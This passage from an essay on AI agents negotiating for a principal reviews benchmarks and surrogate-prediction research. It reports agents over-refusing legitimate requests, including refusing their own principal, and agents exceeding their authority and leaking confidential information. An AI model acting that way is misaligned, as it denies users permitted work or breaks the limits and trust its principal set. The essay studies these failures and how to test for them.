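These figures probably understate what the best current systems can do. Liu tested no leading commercial models and ran the open ones with extended reasoning switched off or set low. But the principal in the test always answers at once and knows what he wants, which makes asking more useful than it would be with Nadia.

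The benchmark is less informative about how agents treat unstated limits. Every scenario states the price limits, and 47 percent of the situations also forbid the agent to mention one tempting fact, such as Ethan's inheritance. Liu does not report separate results for situations with and without that ban, so it is unknown whether stating it helped. The agents held an average of 5.3 sensitive facts and the instructions banned at most one, so some limits must have been unstated. But the others were facts such as a passport number or a diagnosis, which nearly everybody would want an agent to protect.

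A delegate can break a limit even when it has been stated. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated purchase in which the buyer wanted to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone and the agent bought one for 900. Software can block some of these errors. Liu tested one small model with a guard that checks every binding step against the instructions. Breaches of authority fell from 12 to 2 percent of scenarios, but the model still disclosed confidential information in more than half, because the guard did not check messages. A guard that only stops Nadia's delegate from signing would let the letter to the miller through. To stop the letter, it would have to hold back any outgoing message that mentions his lost customer.

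Conduct has no scale in dollars on which to mark out a band, but the delegate can use the probability of a limit instead. It should ask whenever the answer could change its decision. For pressing the miller, the edges of the band depend on how far it can trust her answer:

| Reliability of Nadia's answer | Press without asking below | Ask first between | Hold off without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
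| 70 percent | 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 80 percent | 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 90 percent | 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.57 | 0.57 |

After the conflicting evidence, the probability for Nadia is 0.50. That is above the range in which an 80 percent reliable answer is worth seeking, but within the range for a 90 percent reliable one. Another invented case would therefore waste her time, but a draft of the letter would be worth showing her. The table leaves out the small burden of asking and covers only one question ahead.

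### What caution costs

A delegate also fails its principal if it asks too often or refuses too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* measures this with PrincipalBench, a set of conversations in which an agent has to guard its principal's secrets against a persistent counterpart and also carry out the principal's ordinary requests, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly.

Of the 13 models, nine caused harm in fewer than 20 percent of the conversations. Three did so in more than half, including GPT-5 with 71 percent, and almost all of the harm these three caused came from refusing legitimate requests. These cautious models leaked secrets in 3 percent of conversations, compared with 12 percent for the nine, but they refused legitimate requests in 67 percent, compared with 14 percent. They made about six extra refusals for every leak they avoided. This ratio compares different models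 on one mix of tasks, so it does not show how many extra refusals caution causes per avoided leak in general.

Instructions moved the models along this trade-off without removing it. A set of rules requiring the agent to treat the counterpart as an adversarial stranger made the cautious models even more cautious. In 9 of 12 test conversations, it also led a model to refuse its own principal, apparently because the model mistook her for the stranger. Labelling each message with its sender cut that to 3 of 12. Nadia's delegate will exchange messages with both her and the miller, so it needs such labels too.

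The paper also tried several kinds of training, mostly on small models, and none produced an agent with low rates of both leaks and refusals. The experiments show that these methods failed to overcome the trade-off, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that it is a structural limit.

Liu gave the same rules to one model in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The model then disclosed confidential information in 35 percent of scenarios, down from 54, and exceeded its authority in 3 percent, down from 12. But it also closed deals in 26 percent of scenarios, down from 59, and its faithful successes fell from 30 to 23 percent. The principal must have wanted many of the deals it gave up.

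Both benchmarks mostly concern secrets, so applying their lesson to scruples about the miller is an inference. If the lesson applies there too, it is another reason for each limit to name a particular act. The delegate should count the moves it refuses as well as the breaches it avoids. If it has barred ten moves and Nadia allows eight of them when it reads them back, its starting probabilities are probably too high.

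### Advisers and delegates

Checking back also makes a delegate more like an adviser, because it shows Nadia drafts instead of sending its own letters. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a game in which groups of three traded coloured chips. Each participant played once with an adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own move, and once with a delegate whose moves the player could not veto. The same language model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

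When players were asked which they would want again, 44 percent chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted none of them. People who liked the adviser often mentioned that they stayed in control. The gap was smaller in actual use, with players using the adviser for 55 percent of their proposals and the delegate for 49 percent. They used either one for fewer than 30 percent of their replies to other people's offers.

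Groups with the delegate earned more in total than groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The difference was 0.084 of the maximum possible gain, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted *p* = 0.10). Groups with the adviser or the coach did about as well as those without AI. Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to what they call a human filter. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 percent of the time. Of those changes, 49 percent made the trade smaller and 37 percent made it larger.

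Zhu and colleagues suggest that such cautious offers help to build trust, even though they lower the immediate gain. If so, the filter removes some offers that a principal's unstated limits would rule out, and a delegate without the filter earns more partly by ignoring those limits. The experiment cannot confirm this, because its players were anonymous strangers with no future dealings to protect, and they had only 60 seconds per turn, of which the model used about ten. Many may have made the trades smaller out of caution or haste.

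The AI system can act as Nadia's delegate on matters she has settled and as her adviser on doubtful ones, where it shows her a draft that she can edit. Her edits then become part of the record for next year.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a veto window, in which the system announces a move and makes it unless the user objects in time. This is reasonable for an offer the delegate can withdraw. For the letter to the miller, a veto window amounts to the default of pressing unless the user objects, and it fails in the same way if she does not read the message. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a user who feels obliged to check every announcement gains little from delegating.

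A few set points are therefore better than a stream of notices. The delegate should check back

- before its first message to the miller, when it reads the limits back;
- when it learns something about him that those limits did not cover;
- before any doubtful message that it cannot take back;
- before it signs.

Each check can change the instructions, and the delegate has to apply the change to everything that follows. In 30 percent of the situations in Liu's benchmark, the principal tightened the price limit partway through. Of the agreements that the models reached afterwards, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one. After Nadia changes her mind, the delegate should review its standing offers and withdraw any that she would no longer accept.

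If she does not answer, the delegate can keep negotiating the delivery schedule and the price, and leave the doubtful letter for later. It can also tell the miller that it needs a few days to consult her.

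## Testing whether the inferred limits are the principal's own

A delegate can gather its evidence carefully and still infer the limits of the average baker, or of the language model, rather than Nadia's. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of her real limits. If she has a limit she could state, her answer to a direct question is close to the truth. If the limit is tacit, her verdict on a concrete message is the best available evidence of it. If she has no view yet, the test may create the view it is meant to measure, and the tester has to wait some weeks to find out whether she still holds it.

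### Four tests

The delegate can predict Nadia's verdicts on moves it has never asked her about, and she can then judge those moves herself. She should not see the predictions first, because they could influence her. The analysts who worked with Claude Code sided with it in 86 percent of their choices. The moves should be ones that could come up in a real negotiation, since a test full of blatant lies would be too easy. Comparing her verdicts with the predictions can reveal limits the delegate missed and limits it inferred that she doesn't hold, but not how she would feel once the miller had read the letter.

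If the principal judges some of the same moves again a few weeks later, her repeat verdicts show which of her views are settled. These verdicts don't measure the delegate, but nobody can interpret its score without them.

Nadia can also read everything the delegate wrote to the miller and ask at each message, "Would I have stopped this?" This review can reveal limits that nobody thought to list, because it covers everything the delegate did. It doesn't cover what the delegate chose not to do, so the delegate should keep a log of the moves it passed up and what each might have saved. Nadia should read the transcript before she learns the final price, because a good price may make her lenient. She could also review a rehearsal with a simulated miller, where a breach harms nobody.

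Finally, Nadia's bookkeeper can predict her verdicts on the same held-out moves. His predictions may also be wrong, but if they match her verdicts much more often than the delegate's do, the delegate has missed something that a person who works with her can see.

### Scoring fifty held-out moves

Suppose Nadia judges 50 held-out moves and objects to 10. The delegate flagged 12 moves and was right about 7 of them, so it missed 3 limits and observed 5 needless ones. If every move has the same costs as pressing the miller, the errors come to

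(3 × 20,000 + 5 × 3,000) / 50 = 1,500 euros a move.

Barring everything would cost 40 × 3,000 / 50 = 2,400 euros a move, and barring nothing would cost 10 × 20,000 / 50 = 4,000. The delegate is therefore better than either simple policy. A more cautious delegate that flagged 25 moves and caught 9 of the 10 limits would be slightly better still:

| Delegate | Correct predictions | Cost per move, in euros |
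|---|---|---|
| Bars nothing | 80% | 4,000 |
| Bars everything | 20% | 2,400 |
| Flags 12 moves, 7 correctly | 84% | 1,500 |
| Flags 25 moves, 9 correctly | 66% | 1,360 |

The share of correct predictions is a poor guide here because Nadia doesn't object to most moves. The delegate that bars nothing ranks second of the four by this measure, even though it is the most expensive.

With only 10 real limits, the test also gives only a very rough estimate of the delegate's hit rate. The delegate caught seven, or 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 89 percent. A delegate with a 50 percent chance of catching each limit would still catch seven or more about one time in six. If the true rate were 40 percent and the needless limits stayed the same, the cost would be 2,700 euros a move, and Nadia would do better to bar everything. At a true rate of 90 percent, the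 cost would be 700 euros a move.

To narrow the margin to ten percentage points either way, the test would need about 80 real limits, and so about 400 moves at the same rate of objection, which is more than Nadia will judge. A company could pool results from many principals, but that would measure how well its delegate does on average, not how well it does for her.

### How often the principal agrees with herself

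Nadia's verdicts are the answer key, and the key contains mistakes. Let *r* be the probability that a verdict matches her settled view. If her mistakes are independent, two verdicts on the same move agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

If *r* is 0.9, she agrees with herself 82 percent of the time. A delegate that repeated her earlier verdicts would therefore score 82 percent, and one that knew all her settled views would score 90 percent. No delegate could reliably score higher, because the remaining 10 percent of her verdicts are slips.

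The effect on the hit rate is larger. Suppose Nadia has limits against 10 of the 50 moves but gets one verdict in ten wrong. She objects to 9 of those 10 and, by mistake, to 4 of the other 40. A delegate that knew her limits perfectly would catch 9 of her 13 objections, or 69 percent, and its measured cost would be 1,660 euros a move, so it would look worse than the imperfect delegate above.

The tester can reduce the problem by scoring only the moves on which Nadia gave the same verdict twice. About 41 of the 50 would remain, and on average fewer than one of those would have a wrong verdict. But the moves she wavers on are probably the hard ones, as in the kidney experiments, so the remaining test would be easier than a real negotiation.

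How consistent people are depends on the question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares answers that 200 people gave two weeks apart. People repeated their answers to 80 percent of items from a general social survey and 58 percent of personality items, and repeated their choices in 53 percent of economic games. An exact match is a strict standard, but the correlation between the two rounds of games was also low, at 0.44. Games about money are closer to bargaining than a social survey is, so Nadia's consistency may be well below 82 percent.

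When the same people were simulated twice on Claude Opus 5.5, the two runs matched far more often, in 87 to 96 percent of cases on those three instruments. So a delegate that always gives the same account of Nadia's limits may be repeating a mistake.

The tester should also measure Nadia's own consistency rather than borrow a figure for people in general. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports an irreducible error, the part that no model of the evaluators' preferences could remove, almost four times as large for human evaluators as for GPT-4o. But that figure pools many people, so it combines each evaluator's inconsistency with the differences between evaluators.

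Nadia may also change her mind, as seriously ill patients often do, and that is not a mistake. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found 10 in which at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. The patients' health, emotions and understanding of their prognosis all played a part. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in 61 percent of them, while five other preferences, such as being comfortable, were stable in at least 80 percent.

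The delegate cannot tell a change of mind from a slip with only two rounds of verdicts, but a third can help. If Nadia objects in March but says "fine" in April and again in May, she has probably changed her mind, and the delegate should follow her later view.

### Relatives who predict patients' wishes

Medical researchers have tested predictions of unstated wishes for decades. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, a relative or another surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. They test this by describing a hypothetical illness to someone who is healthy or still competent, asking what treatment that person would want, and asking a surrogate to predict the answer.

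*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who had not.

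The finding about discussion is disputed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median agreement of 71 percent, lists a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy. It also lists a 1997 study in which surrogates who heard the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. *I Wish I Knew*, however, describes evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". A general conversation may therefore make a delegate more confident about Nadia's limits without making it more accurate.

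Surrogates' own preferences also influence their judgments. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A bookkeeper who hates conflict may overestimate how many moves Nadia would object to.

Some of the agreement in these studies reflects only what most people want. A study of hypothetical strokes with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports 76.5 percent agreement overall. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves clots, and surrogates predicted 96 percent of the answers correctly. Anyone who had said "yes" for every patient would have scored 97.5 percent. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

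*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the stroke scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The delegate that flagged 12 of Nadia's moves achieved 84 percent agreement, and chance alone would produce 65.6 percent, so its kappa is 0.53.

A prediction based on other people's wishes can be as accurate as one made by a relative acting as the patient's surrogate. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a crude rule drawn from opinion research. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in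 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures exceed 68 percent, probably because the scenarios that could be used in the comparison were easier.

Nadia's delegate should face the same comparison. If the survey of bakers alone predicts her verdicts as well as the delegate does after reading nine years of email, the delegate has learnt nothing useful about her.

### Predictors built from a patient's own data

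The rule treats everyone alike, and critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from other people's does not respect the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes fine-tuning a language model on one patient's emails, health records, questionnaires and choices between hypothetical options. The model, called P4, would predict which treatment the patient wants, how strongly, and how the patient would like others to make the decision.

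Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's records contain a statement that bears on the decision, because the family should read that statement, with its date and context, rather than the model's version. If the records contain no such statement, Marchegiani considers the model unhelpful, because it relies on patterns in the general population but expresses them in the patient's voice, so the family may mistake a guess for knowledge. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that shows the patient's own words.

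Nadia's delegate can adopt most of this. When it claims she would not want to bring up the mouldy flour, it should show her the email in which she closed the matter. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is a pattern, such as six occasions on which she let a price stand. No single email states that limit, but the delegate can list all six occasions and let her judge what they mean.

In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate such predictions, because an unconscious patient cannot confirm them and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend comparing predictors on hypothetical cases that competent people have judged and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity. They also mention two commentators' suggestion that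 patients could approve or edit the predictions in advance, which is close to reading the inferred limits back to Nadia.

Early tests have produced mixed results. Two of P4's critics, Starke and Jox, later helped develop a simpler predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that the predictor used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether people would want resuscitation, with up to 70.6 percent accuracy. It was more accurate than the participants' partners but about as accurate as surrogates in other studies, and it covers only one decision.

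Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4's accuracy averaged about 70 percent. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found little or no improvement when language models saw 20 of a person's earlier decisions. Simple models fitted to the same 20 decisions did much better, with a small neural network reaching 82 percent when people had to choose one of the two patients. The decisions therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use. For this reason, a delegate should fit a simple model to Nadia's verdicts, as described earlier, and not just paste them into its instructions.

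Explanations may not help a machine predict verdicts either. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), language models that read participants' written reasons predicted no better than a weighted sum fitted to the participants' choices.

National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the highest figure, 86.7 percent agreement between the project's own early prototype and its users, but gives no sample size or description of the test. The prototype is meant to help people think through their choices, so if users saw its suggestion before answering, some of that agreement may be the result of persuasion.

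### Where bargaining differs

The main difference is that the delegate can ask Nadia, whereas surrogates reached 68 percent accuracy by predicting the choices of patients nobody could ask. A delegate that is only 68 percent sure of Nadia's verdict can show her the letter, so the medical figures don't set an upper limit on the accuracy of a delegate that checks back. They do suggest that it should rely little on prediction alone, especially since relatives have often known the patient for decades.

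Surrogates also choose from a few treatments that a doctor proposes, and they know that a decision is due. A delegate invents its own moves, so it can breach a limit without noticing that it needed to predict what the principal would accept. A held-out test supplies the moves, so it misses this failure, but a transcript review can catch it.

The two cases also differ in how serious each error is. Unwanted treatment and unwanted death are both grave for a patient, but for Nadia a missed limit is much worse than the opposite error. Overall accuracy is therefore a more sensible score for the patient's case than for hers. Treatment decisions also involve no opposing negotiator like the miller, who has an interest in what the delegate believes and may claim that Nadia promised never to change the payment terms.

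### Satisfaction and diligence

A satisfaction survey is easier to run than any of these tests, but Nadia can report only what she notices, and she can't learn from the contract about the letter or the discounts the delegate passed up. In Project Deal, people with a weaker delegate got worse deals without noticing, although prices are easier to compare than a delegate's manners. Trust is also a poor guide to whether a delegate has judged the principal's wishes correctly. The chronically ill patients in *Substituted judgment*, a 1991 study, trusted their relatives and doctors to predict their wishes more than the accuracy of the predictions justified.

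A tester can instead look at how the delegate worked. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (Payne et al., 2026) has AI agents schedule meetings and buy products for a user, and gives each agent two scores from 0 to 1. "Outcome optimality" is the share of the available value that the agent won for its user. "Due diligence" is the share of its decisions that match those of a fixed program representing a reasonable agent. The program gathers the relevant facts, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when better options have run out.

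An agent that scores at least 0.5 on both outcome and diligence is "robust". One with a good outcome but poor diligence is "lucky", one with good diligence but a poor outcome is "ineffective", and one that fails on both is "negligent". GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95 percent of the purchasing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90 percent, because they negotiated diligently but gave away nearly all the surplus. A test of outcomes alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of failure.

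The outcome score is wrong for Nadia because the delegate would score higher for pressing the miller than for sparing him. Microsoft acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure relationships or reputation, and that pushing too hard can damage a valuable relationship. The agents also receive their user's preferences at the start, so they don't have to infer any. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) adds that a language model plays the other side, so the outcome depends partly on that model.

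These omissions could do harm if developers train models on such scores. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains a small model on six kinds of interaction, including both of Microsoft's, partly to correct its "excessive accommodation". The agents bargained so badly that much of this correction is needed. But tasks without unstated limits don't reward restraint, so a model trained to win more value in them may treat Nadia's consideration for the miller as a fault.

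Scoring diligence suits limits better than the benchmark's own tasks might suggest. A tester could check whether the delegate wrote down the facts about the miller's position, compared each planned message with the list of limits, asked Nadia when her answer could change its decision, and held back the letter until she replied. The tester can check all this without knowing her real limits, so the score works even when she has not formed any. If the delegate pressed the miller without asking Nadia and she turned out not to mind, the delegate was lucky. A delegate can also follow every step and still misjudge her, so the score cannot replace her verdicts.

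### Comparing the four methods

As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare invented cases, clarifying questions, past dealings and social norms on the same principals, in bargaining or elsewhere. The Swiss study comes fairly close, because it compares predictions from demographic data, from information that health records would probably contain and from richer data on personal preferences, both with each other and with partners' guesses. But it doesn't test questions against invented cases, and it predicts whether people want resuscitation, which is not a limit on how somebody else may act.

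Such a study has to account for the way asking people questions changes their views. Past dealings and norms don't raise this problem, because a delegate can apply both without saying anything to Nadia. But a question about the miller's troubles may shape her verdict on an invented case about a grower's troubles, so she can't give a fresh response to both. For each principal, the researchers could divide the 50 moves at random into three groups, ask direct questions about one, use invented cases for another and leave the third alone. A few weeks later, each principal would judge the actual message for every move without seeing any predictions. Comparing how often she objects to the untouched moves with how often she objects to the others would show how far the asking had shifted her views.

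The study would need about 290 real limits in each group of moves to have an 80 percent chance of telling a hit rate of 70 percent from one of 80 percent. That would take about 90 principals if each objects to 10 moves in 50, or more if one person's limits tend to go together. The principals should have real suppliers, and they should include people who don't enjoy explaining themselves. In the heart transplant study, the weighted sum was better at predicting participants who had written explanations than participants in general, so a study of people willing to explain themselves would probably overstate how well any method works for people who have never put their limits into words.
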